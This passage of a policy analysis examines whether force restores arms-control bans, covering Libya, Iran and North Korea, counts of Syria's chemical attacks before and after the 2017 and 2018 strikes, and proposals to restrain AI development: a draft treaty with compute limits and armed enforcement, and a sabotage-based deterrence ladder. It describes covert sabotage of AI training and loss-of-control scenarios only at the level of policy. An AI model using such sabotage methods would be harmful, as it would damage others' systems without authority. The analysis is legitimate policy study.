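In March 2011, with the Security Council's authorisation to protect civilians, the United States, Britain, France and others bombed Qaddafi's forces during a rebellion, and rebels killed him that October. The attack had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Pauly reviewed the memoirs of President Obama's advisers and found that none of the senior ones appears to have mentioned the 2003 bargain. Obama recalls that a few younger staff members worried that Iran might conclude it needed a bomb, but the discussion moved on.

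Within days, on 22 March, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman called the crisis in Libya "a serious lesson", in the translation printed by Workers World in *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*. PRI (2011) quotes him as saying that Libya's disarmament had been "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The “Libya Model” and What’s Next in North Korea* reports that he also called having one's own strength the only way to keep the peace. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya’s Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* recounts that in 2016 North Korea's state news agency named Saddam and Qaddafi as rulers who had given up their programmes and been destroyed. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, drew the same lesson and said that Iran had increased its nuclear efforts.

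North Korea's statements about Libya are weaker evidence of its motives than they seem, because a government that had already decided to keep its nuclear weapons would have cited Libya whatever it privately believed. North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, before Qaddafi fell in 2011, so his fall cannot explain why it built them, though it may have made the government less willing to bargain them away.

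Four years after Libya's collapse, Iran departed from Khamenei's words and accepted the limits of the 2015 agreement and closer inspections. But it kept many of its centrifuges, and with them the means to start again, perhaps because it had seen what happened to Qaddafi after he shipped his out of the country. In the earlier model, Libya's fate could have raised *q* in Tehran without making a bomb the best response, since Iran could hedge.

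### Iran's halt of 2003

In the National Intelligence Estimate *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (2007), American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran's military had been developing nuclear weapons under government direction until the autumn of 2003. They were equally confident that it stopped that autumn, while Libya was negotiating, and that the halt lasted at least several years. By "weapons program" they meant weapon design and secret work on uranium, not the declared enrichment plant at Natanz, where Iran resumed enrichment in January 2006. The Department of Energy and the council that drafted the estimate had only moderate confidence that the whole weapons programme had stopped.

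The agencies also judged with high confidence that Iran had acted "primarily in response to increasing international scrutiny and pressure" after others exposed its undeclared nuclear work. The published text does not mention the invasion of Iraq. Fear of the American army next door may still have played a part, because exposure is alarming partly for what other countries may do in response. Iran's secret plants became public in August 2002 and American troops reached Baghdad in April 2003, so it is nearly impossible to separate the two pressures by date. Still, the agencies knew about the invasion when they chose to cite exposure.

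U.S. intelligence agencies concluded that Iran weighed benefits and risks and was not rushing to a weapon regardless of the consequences. Some combination of threats and opportunities might therefore prolong the halt in its nuclear weapons program, if Iran's leaders found both credible. Many readers took the estimate to mean that pressure was no longer needed. The CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* calls this ironic because the agencies had credited pressure with the halt.

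Three governments on bad terms with Washington acted differently after the invasion of Iraq. Libya surrendered its programme, Iran stopped designing a weapon but resumed enriching uranium in 2006, and North Korea went on to test a bomb. They differed in how advanced their programmes were, what they were offered, and how well they could retaliate. Governments do not seem to all draw the same conclusion from an invasion alone.

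### Reactions since June 2025

People most often name Saudi Arabia, Turkey, South Korea, Japan and Poland as possible future nuclear powers. None has left the treaty or declared a weapons programme since the first strikes on Iran. Several have talked about nuclear weapons, but most were doing so before the strikes, for domestic or regional reasons.

Saudi Arabia condemned Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, although it has more to fear from an Iranian bomb than almost any other country. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". By that reasoning, a strike that keeps Iran from getting a bomb also removes the Saudi motive for getting one. But in September 2025, eight days after Israel bombed Hamas officials in Qatar, Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. Pakistan's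 defence minister first suggested that the pact covered those weapons, then played this down. The two governments had long discussed such a pact, so neither the raid on Qatar nor the war on Iran can fully explain it.

Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, complained in 2019 that other countries had nuclear missiles while Turkey was told it could not have them. During the twelve-day war in 2025, he announced that Turkey would build up its stocks of medium- and long-range missiles. That buildup is a response to the fighting, but it is conventional and does not violate the NPT.

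In a poll from the spring of 2025, before the first strikes on Iran, the Asan Institute, a research centre in Seoul, found that about 76% of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons, up from about 71% a year earlier. Support was already rising because of North Korea's arsenal and doubts about American protection, so a higher figure in a later poll would not by itself show that the strikes changed opinion. A survey experiment could separate the causes better by having half the respondents read about the attacks on Iran and half read about something else before they all answered the same question. The experiment would still measure only public opinion, and South Korea's government has said it will not build a bomb.

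Japan's government had to repeat its promise not to have nuclear weapons in December 2025, after an official in the prime minister's office told reporters that the country ought to have them. In March 2025, three months before the attack on Iran, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons. He was concerned about Russia and about whether the United States would still defend Europe.

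These countries' conduct gives little support to either side so far. The clearest change in enrichment plans is South Korea's. In November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, which would bring the country closer to a weapon capability. South Korea negotiated this with its ally as part of a wider agreement on trade and defence. Saudi Arabia has also long wanted to enrich uranium, and in November 2025 it and the United States declared that they had finished negotiating a civil nuclear agreement. Saudi Arabia had already become more open to inspections by the end of 2024, when it gave up an exemption from most routine checks.

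Four of the five are American treaty allies, and Saudi Arabia is a close partner. None has much reason to think that the United States will bomb it for complying, so they are the wrong countries to search for that fear. It should appear first among governments that the United States or Israel regards as enemies, which are few, secretive and hard to poll. For the allies, the strikes matter more as evidence of how the United States behaves and how busy its forces are elsewhere.

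### Why secret programmes take years to appear

If a government decided in the summer of 2025 to start work on a bomb, outsiders probably wouldn't know yet. Between 1978 and 1981 Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate and declared only 1,000 of them to the IAEA. Its scientists also separated plutonium in 1984 in breach of safeguards. In a report on the second half of 1999, the CIA still described Libya's nuclear work as "nascent and still rudimentary". American and British intelligence identified Libya as a customer of Khan's only in about 2002. Israeli intelligence, which had strong reason to look, learned of his network only when the United States told it.

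Governments can also take years to notice that a programme has stopped. In May 2005, about a year and a half after Iran's halt, American intelligence agencies, the best-funded in the world, had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. They corrected this assessment in 2007. An analyst who relied on it in 2005 would have misjudged how Iran had reacted to the invasion of Iraq.

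The lack of newly discovered secret programmes since the first strikes in June 2025 is weak evidence that no government has started one. A rough calculation can assume that outsiders have a 10% chance each year of discovering any given secret programme, which is generous compared with Libya's case. If three governments had each started one just after the strikes, the chance that all three would still be hidden would be about 64% in late November 2026 and about 4% by the middle of 2035.

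## Did air strikes restore the ban on chemical weapons in Syria?

Researchers can check how force affects a treaty sooner in Syria's civil war than in nuclear cases, because a nuclear programme can stay hidden for years, while victims of a gas attack reach hospitals the same day. Researchers can therefore count violations before and after each threat or strike.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, holding and using chemical weapons. Unlike the NPT, it exempts no member, so all 193 must declare and destroy any chemical weapons they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects members to check that they comply. Members can restrict a violator's rights and take grave cases to the Security Council, but the Convention gives them no right to attack the violator.

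Punishing the use of a weapon differs from preventing its possession in two ways. Destroying a reactor takes away the benefit of cheating, but a raid after a gas attack comes too late to do that. If *B* is now the military advantage of using gas and *p* the chance of being bombed for it, a government does better to refrain only if (*p* − *q*)*C* > *B*, which is harder to meet than the earlier condition for a weapons programme. On the other hand, the government knows exactly what it has to stop doing, and outsiders can see whether it has stopped.

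### The threat of 2013

In August 2012 President Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line". On 21 August 2013 Bashar al-Assad's forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, outside Damascus. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the attack killed roughly 1,400 people. Obama prepared air strikes, but Britain's parliament voted against joining them, and he asked Congress for approval. In September he postponed the strikes, and the United States and Russia agreed that Syria would give up its arsenal. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 October.

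Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. Bombing could not have removed them safely, so the threat of strikes achieved more than the strikes would have. But Lewis and Tertrais (2017) say in *The Thick Red Line* that the United States bungled the execution of its policy and needlessly harmed relations with France, which had been ready to attack.

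Theorists usually expect it to be harder to make a government give something up than to deter it from acting, because everyone sees it yield. In Syria, deterrence proved harder. In *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, Quillen (2026) reviews a book on the case by the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, with Matthew Moran and Wyn Bowen. They argue that Assad wanted above all to stay in power, and that Russia's backing assured him he could do so even if he disarmed. Obama could not give that assurance, because he had called for Assad to go, and Assad had watched NATO help to bring down Qaddafi after Libya disarmed. The case fits the earlier argument that a joint threat works best when someone can also assure the target that it will receive the promised reward.

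### Counting the attacks

The 2013 deal did not cover chlorine because Syria also used it to purify water, according to WJCT's *More Than 300 Chemical Attacks Launched During Syrian Civil War, Study Says*. Using chlorine as a weapon still breaks the Convention. In April 2014, government helicopters began dropping chlorine canisters on rebel towns.

The fullest record comes from the Global Public Policy Institute, a research centre in Berlin. In *Nowhere to Hide*, Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks and accepted 336. They attribute about 98% of these to the government and the rest to Islamic State. The table shows the number of attacks on their list alongside the nine that UN and OPCW investigators had attributed to the government by early 2023.

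| Period | Attacks on the list | Of these, sarin | Attributed to the government by UN or OPCW investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 to the postponed strikes of September 2013 | 37 | 10 | 0 |
| From then until the strike of 7 April 2017 | 258 | 7 | 7 |
| From 7 April 2017 until the strikes of 14 April 2018 | 41 | 0 | 2 |
| From then until January 2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows zero because the UN team that confirmed the use of sarin at Ghouta had no authority to name the culprit. The list counts attacks, not deaths, so Ghouta and a nearby suburb hit the same day are only two entries. Its early figures are probably too low, because doctors had little experience recognising gas injuries before August 2013. By May 2020, Lütkefend and Schneider (2020), in *Methodology*, had raised the total to 349 and expected it to keep rising.

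The list shows no attacks for almost four months after the 2013 threat. Attacks then resumed, mostly with chlorine. The list includes only one sarin case between September 2013 and December 2016, and that case rests on the lowest grade of evidence the researchers accept. The disarmament deal had therefore ended most of the government's use of sarin, its deadliest weapon, but the government was still willing to use gas.

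### What the Shayrat strike changed

On 4 April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Three days later, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the air base it said the attacking aircraft had used.

Schneider and Lütkefend write that both the Shayrat strike and the later one re-established deterrence, but their own list of attacks supports this only for sarin. Outside Aleppo province, government chemical attacks rose from 29 in the year before the Shayrat strike to 39 in the year after, with the first of those 39 coming 15 days after it. The national total fell from 62 to 39, but 33 of the 62 were in Aleppo province, where the rebels lost their last city districts in December 2016. These counts exclude two attacks on the day of the strike.

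The list includes six sarin attacks in the four months before the Shayrat strike and none afterwards, although it gives no agent for 15 of the 39 attacks in the following year. Fear of another strike is a plausible reason the sarin attacks stopped. But the list also has a gap of nearly 22 months between sarin attacks in 2015 and 2016, before anyone had bombed the government for using sarin. The first year or two after Shayrat without a listed sarin attack could have been a similar gap.

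The government had a cheap substitute for sarin in chlorine, which killed few people directly (188 by local medics' count) but sank into the cellars where families sheltered from shelling and terrified them or drove them out. Suppose, for illustration, that the government gains 3 units from using any gas and loses 2 from a one-night raid. Even a certain raid would not stop it using gas. But if it gains only 1 unit more from sarin than from chlorine, it would do better to switch to chlorine once using sarin raises the chance of a raid by more than 50 percentage points. Quillen notes that repeated chlorine attacks had brought little international response, which left Assad unsure where the red line was. After the Shayrat strike, he could reasonably conclude that it lay between sarin and chlorine.

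### Did the 2018 strikes end the attacks?

On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped two chlorine canisters on Douma, the last rebel town in Eastern Ghouta, killing at least 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired about 100 missiles at a research centre in Damascus and two sites near Homs. CNAS's *Operational-Level Strikes Finally Enforce Obama's Red Line* (2018) stresses that these strikes targeted the core of the chemical programme, whereas the Shayrat strike had hit aircraft. They were also the first Western strikes in response to the use of chlorine.

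Schneider and Lütkefend found no further attack in the next nine months, more than twice as long as any earlier gap on their list. In the best-known later allegation, the United States said in September 2019 that Syria had used chlorine that May in Latakia province, but the United States did not strike again. The Washington Institute had warned in April 2018 that such strikes "have a shelf life" and that Assad would probably test the attackers again. If the American allegation is right, he did so once but did not return to regular use.

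The Syrian government could still carry out chlorine attacks after the strikes. Chlorine is easy to buy, and 10 to 15 of the helicopters that could drop it were still flying in July 2018. So the government must have stopped using gas either because it feared punishment or no longer needed to.

Good evidence supports the second explanation. Peaks in chemical attacks coincided with the war's large battles, and Douma surrendered the day after the gas attack, six days before the missile strikes. By the summer the government had retaken the south, and in September Russia and Turkey agreed on a truce for Idlib, the main region still in rebel hands. With fewer hard battles to fight, the government would have used less gas even without the air strikes.

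But the government had also been winning in Aleppo in late 2016 and in Eastern Ghouta in early 2018, and it used gas heavily in both. When it attacked Idlib in 2019 and early 2020, it faced the same kind of resistance in a region it had often gassed before. Local groups there could carry evidence across the Turkish border, and Schneider and Lütkefend rate their reporting among the most reliable in the country, so dozens of chlorine attacks would very likely have been noticed. The 2018 strikes therefore probably had some effect. They may have worked partly through pressure from Russia, which had officers with Syrian units and did not want more Western missiles landing near them.

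Assad's fall in December 2024 fits neither explanation neatly. He was losing power and the United States was making no threat over chemical weapons, yet he used none. Moran, Bowen and Knopf attribute this to the speed of the collapse and the weakness of his army. Quillen replies that if Assad used gas when he felt his survival was in danger, he should at least have tried to use it then. Both points are fair, and an army that disintegrates in under two weeks may not carry out any order, so the episode provides little evidence about deterrence.

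### Punishment before the verdict

Syria had not attacked any of the three states that bombed it, and the Security Council had not authorised the strikes. In Resolution 2118, which endorsed the 2013 deal, the Council said it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke the deal, but doing so required another vote, which Russia could veto. The American government published a legal opinion only on the president's powers under American law. Only Britain set out a full legal case. It claimed that a state may use force to relieve extreme human suffering if there is convincing evidence of the suffering, there is no practical alternative, and the force is proportionate. Few governments accept this exception to the UN Charter, and most lawyers regard an armed reprisal as illegal even when it responds to a crime.

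Other states were far more tolerant of the strikes on Syria than of Israel's strike on Osirak, which the UN Security Council condemned unanimously. A Russian draft resolution condemning the 2018 strikes received three of fifteen votes. That did not make the strikes lawful, but it suggests that governments object less to illegal force when it responds to a violation they have all just seen.

The states that struck Syria did not wait for inspectors' findings. UN and OPCW investigators blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun chemical attack six months after the Shayrat strike, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The 2018 strikes came before OPCW inspectors had reached Douma, and the organisation did not name the Syrian air force as responsible until January 2023. At Al Kibar, too, the formal finding came years after the strike. The Douma finding supported the accusation against Syria,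 though Russia still rejects it. If it had cleared Syria, the states that carried out the strikes would have bombed a treaty member for something it had not done.

In 2021 the Convention's members themselves penalised Syria. The OPCW had given Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve 19 open questions about its original declaration. When Syria missed the deadline, the members suspended its voting rights and barred it from holding office in the organisation (Al-Bab, 2025), which they had never done to any country before. This had no visible effect on Assad, who left the questions unanswered until he fell from power.

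### What Assad kept

Inspectors first saw some of the hidden sites in March 2025, three months after the new government took over. The Star's *Chemical weapons inspectors granted access to Assad-era sites in Syria, say sources* (2025) reports that some of the five sites they visited had been looted or bombed. Israel had said in December 2024 that it was attacking suspected chemical weapons sites to keep extremists from getting the weapons. As with the bombed reactor, such raids may have destroyed evidence that inspectors now need.

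In May 2026 the searches uncovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered* reports more than 70, along with raw ingredients for sarin. Some of the rockets were the type that hit Ghouta. Syria declared 26 sites in 2013, but inspectors may still have to check more than 100 others, according to the United Nations' *Over 100 Additional Sites May Be Linked to Syria's Chemical-Weapons Programme*. UN News reports that in the Security Council, France said the finds were only beginning to reveal what Assad had hidden, while Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame.

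These finds make the 2013 deal less valuable, but not worthless. Seventy munitions are few compared with 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but nobody knows yet how much is left. If the rockets and ingredients were still usable after 2018, Assad kept the means to carry out sarin attacks and chose not to, which is relevant to the argument about deterrence.

The new government has given inspectors more than 60,000 pages of documents and arranged 32 visits. In September 2026 it was working with them to destroy the weapons, according to a state news agency report, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026). The same agency reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) that the OPCW's director-general praised the government's cooperation on 24 November. Syria's chemical weapons case is therefore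 closing, like its nuclear one, because Assad's opponents drove him out.

### A stated breach and a single night

As far as anyone can tell, the strikes of 2017 and 2018 did not frighten any other member of the Convention, and none left it. The attackers had said which act they would punish, finished each operation within hours, and did not make Assad's removal a condition for stopping. A government that did not use chemical weapons had no reason to raise its estimate of *q*. Iran, by contrast, could not tell in 2026 what it would have to do to end the danger, because the United States had given several reasons for the war.

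The same limits kept the strikes from doing much else. First responders counted more than 23,000 projectiles fired at Eastern Ghouta in the 2018 campaign and only 19 chlorine attacks. Because the threat covered only gas, the government could continue its conventional attacks. Schneider and Lütkefend wanted the strikes to destroy the government's helicopters, which dropped both chlorine and ordinary barrel bombs. That would probably have saved more lives, but it would also have helped one side in the war and given Assad less reason to believe that giving up gas would stop the strikes.

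The air strikes on Syria also did not protect the ban from stronger states. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops, and nobody proposed bombing Russian air bases in response.

This method could enforce a nuclear treaty only against acts that outsiders can see, such as expelling inspectors or enriching uranium to weapon grade at a monitored plant. A state can publicly reverse these acts by readmitting the inspectors or diluting the uranium. A state accused of having a hidden programme may have no comparable way to show compliance, as Iraq found in 2003.

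## What force do proposals for limiting AI call for?

The states that bombed Syria in 2017 and 2018 could cite a ban on chemical weapons that almost every government had accepted. No treaty limits how capable an AI system may be. Anyone who proposes to stop dangerous AI by force therefore has to write the rule first or argue that force is justified without one. Most such proposals concern superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

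### What governments control now

The firmest controls are American limits on the export of AI chips, the specialised processors that developers need to train advanced systems. The Trump administration tightened these limits on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The controls resemble the nuclear suppliers' rules, but no treaty accompanies them. They slow a rival down but do not limit what anyone may build in the United States.

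In September, six American companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The United States and China have also begun to talk. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next exchange was due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The name is misleading because the White House now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*,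 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement covers how armies use AI and doesn't limit how capable developers can make it. At the same summit, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). By 21 November, neither government had announced a binding limit on the systems its companies may train.

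### What a limit would measure

Nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium because nobody can make a bomb without one or the other. The nearest equivalent for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limiting training compute. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

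Compute also depends on objects that inspectors can find. Few factories make advanced AI chips, and developers put thousands of these chips together in data centres. Scher and colleagues think a site with more than 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity demand, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000. They expect sites with fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

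### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

A November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would forbid every member to develop superintelligence or to allow anyone on its territory to do so. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and most other states would join under their influence. The researchers admit that the political will for this does not exist.

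The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use. The last column of the table gives the time a run of each size would take on 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, under the draft's optimistic assumptions about chip performance.

| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Only with inspectors' approval and listed techniques | A week to two years |
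| Above 10^24 | Banned | More than two years |

Developers already train models with more computation than the upper threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, but further training of them would have a separate limit of 10^23 operations.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Members would have 120 days to find, register and gather the larger groups.

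This rule makes a banned run outside the declared sites impractically slow, but it does not slow a government that takes over a declared site. By the table's arithmetic, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the upper threshold in about three hours. Many existing models have already passed it, so doing so would not be dangerous in itself. But if a government meant to go much further, inspectors would have little time to notice and other governments would have little time to respond.

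The thresholds would also lose their value as researchers found more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and no inspector would have to approve it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, at which the same reduction would take about 13 months. The draft therefore also bans research that makes general AI more capable or more efficient to train. The NPT has no comparable ban on research and does not forbid physicists to study fission.

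An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each run in the middle band in writing, wherever it took place. Other governments might well resent this. But the draft's central ban treats countries more equally than the NPT does, because the two leading powers would give up the same thing as everyone else.

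### When the draft allows force

Unlike the NPT, the MIRI draft has an enforcement clause. Article XII authorises "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues explain that treaties usually leave such threats implicit. They state this one because they think a clear threat deters better and because stating it lets them set limits on it.

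Any member could attack without a vote. The Executive Council may recommend an attack when it settles a dispute, and it reviews afterwards whether each attack was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it finds against the attacker, it can call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions in return. But because the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a ruling against itself, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can.

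The draft lets each member attack on its own judgement for the sake of speed, but this gives up the main protection that a joint threat offers compliant states. Under its dispute procedure, an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The drafters hope that other members will wait for a ruling before they act.

The attacker needs "credible evidence" that somebody is conducting, or is about to conduct, activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a government would only have to show that the training run was too large, without proving intent. That is easier to establish than a plan to build a bomb, but the makers of an oversized translation model could face the same presumption as a secret superintelligence project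 unless they had obtained one of the draft's exemptions for safe uses.

Under the draft, members should use force only after trying trade restrictions or sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But the draft waives this order in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Since a large data centre can do so much in a few hours, an attacker could claim that almost any serious case was urgent. The order would probably restrain members most while a country was still buying chips or building a site, when sanctions had time to work.

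The rules for stopping are the best part of the article. The attacker must publish a statement, when it attacks or as soon as security permits, naming the activities it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to change a government, take territory or pursue wider military aims. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or when the attacker itself decides that the threat is over. Neither Saddam Hussein in the 1990s nor Iran in 2026 had such a promise.

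The draft does not settle who verifies that a target has given up its chips, so the attacker might dispute that it has. Destroying chips also does not remove models that have already been trained, so a state could meet the stated conditions and still keep a dangerous one. Barnett points out that the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and that no known method can prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

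Members also promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action or treat it as aggression. It is hard to believe that a government would keep that promise after an attack on its data centres. As precedents for Article XII, Scher and colleagues list sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. Inspectors lost access after both the 1998 bombing and the 2025 strikes, which makes these awkward precedents for an agreement that depends on inspections.

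### Attacking a country that never signed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the idea of bombing a data centre widely known in an essay for *Time* magazine in March 2023. He called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war less than a breach of the halt.

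An attack on a country that has not signed an AI treaty cannot be treaty enforcement, because the country is not bound by the treaty. Israel's arsenal does not break the NPT for the same reason. Yudkowsky justifies such an attack as self-defence. He expects that a superintelligence built by anyone with present methods would kill everyone on Earth, including the citizens of states that had agreed to stop, so the danger is the same whether or not the builder has signed. He has also stressed that he meant action by governments under an international agreement, not violence by individuals.

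The MIRI draft puts the same reasoning into legal language. Article XII covers both members and non-members. It invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and states that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. In a note, Scher and colleagues compare a single superintelligence built by a non-member to a mass thermonuclear exchange. A member that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain open to attack afterwards. This clause is meant to keep members from escaping the limits by withdrawing, as North Korea did with the NPT.

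The legal argument is weak because a training run is not an imminent attack. The UN Charter takes precedence over other treaties under Article 103, so members of a coalition could not remove an outsider's protection under the Charter by agreeing among themselves. They would have a stronger case for attacking a fellow member, because that state would have consented to such attacks in advance, though it could still argue that it had withdrawn its consent.

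The moral argument for force depends on the forecast. If a particular data centre were nearly certain to kill everyone, few people would care whether its owner had signed a treaty. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and think that is already far too high. But that figure is for AI development as a whole. A government deciding whether to bomb one site needs to know how much that site adds to the danger, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate this. Begin acted on a similar worst case when he ordered the bombing of Osirak.

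### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect a voluntary halt to fail because armies want the capabilities it would forbid, and they write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged."

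They call their alternative mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Suppose one country is close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others. Its rivals would be at its mercy if it kept control of the system, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control, so its rivals have reason to wreck the project before it is finished. A government that expects this will not start such a project, or will stop before finishing it. They set out the possible attacks as a ladder of escalation.

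| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and entering their devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, secretly spoiling its training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

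Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM mostly as a description of how states will behave anyway. They write that physical attacks are "likely unnecessary", and they want better cyberattacks, partly to avoid the need for bombing, and large data centres built far from cities. But the paper also recommends that states spy on each other's AI developers and expand their means of sabotage, and the arrangement works only if rivals believe that the higher steps of escalation are available.

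The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a country that launches nuclear missiles expects to be destroyed in return, whereas a country that starts a forbidden AI project mainly expects to lose the project. Iklé would have called taking away the project a restorative measure, and he thought such measures deter poorly. The country would lose more than Iraq did at Osirak, because a leading data centre costs many billions of dollars and usually does ordinary commercial work as well. A government that thought success would make it supreme might still take the risk.

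Covert sabotage is the gentlest form of attack and the least useful for deterrence. Training often goes wrong for innocent reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it hides the saboteur. But a developer that blames its own software will fix the fault and start again, and other governments will never hear that it was punished. A threat has to be known to deter, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept this when they write that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge.

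### Where is the red line?

MAIM punishes "destabilizing" projects, but no agreed test separates these from the rest. The clearest candidate for such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and each generation designs the next. A full recursion is easy to recognise, but companies hand over research to AI one task at a time before reaching it, and a rival would have to decide when to act.

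Under this proposal, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival considers the risk unacceptable, so in practice the most nervous rival sets the limit. In the earlier model, that makes *q* high as well as *p*, since a country that has kept to every reasonable limit may still alarm a rival. The MIRI draft's fixed number of operations is a cruder limit, but a government can tell in advance whether it is complying.

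A second difficulty is monitoring rivals' progress. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that this kind of deterrence would require states to do so more reliably than MAIM's proponents suppose. A state may attack a harmless project because it overestimates a rival, or attack too late because it underestimates one.

Hendrycks and colleagues had conceded much of this in their paper, which lists defining escalation thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects among the "wicked" problems that have no final technical solution. But they think spying on most AI companies is easy, since a single unknown flaw in a phone or in office messaging software may be enough. They also expect the threat of sabotage to make governments accept inspections, because a country is less likely to have its data centres sabotaged if it can show that they only serve customers. They suggest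 that AI systems could eventually inspect a site and report only whether it was breaking the limits, without revealing trade or military secrets.

Inspections would answer both objections fairly well. But inspectors need to know what counts as a breach, and both sides need to accept their findings. States that agreed on those two things would have most of a treaty. MAIM may therefore be better understood as a way to get rivals to negotiate than as a substitute for an agreement. The people who proposed it do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

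### Would shared fear be enough?

Shortly before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. A government races because it believes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But its rival must then believe the same, and may go to war to stop the government from building it. A system that powerful would also be hard to control, especially for developers in a hurry. A government that thinks this through should therefore prefer that both sides stop, as long as it can trust its rival to do so.

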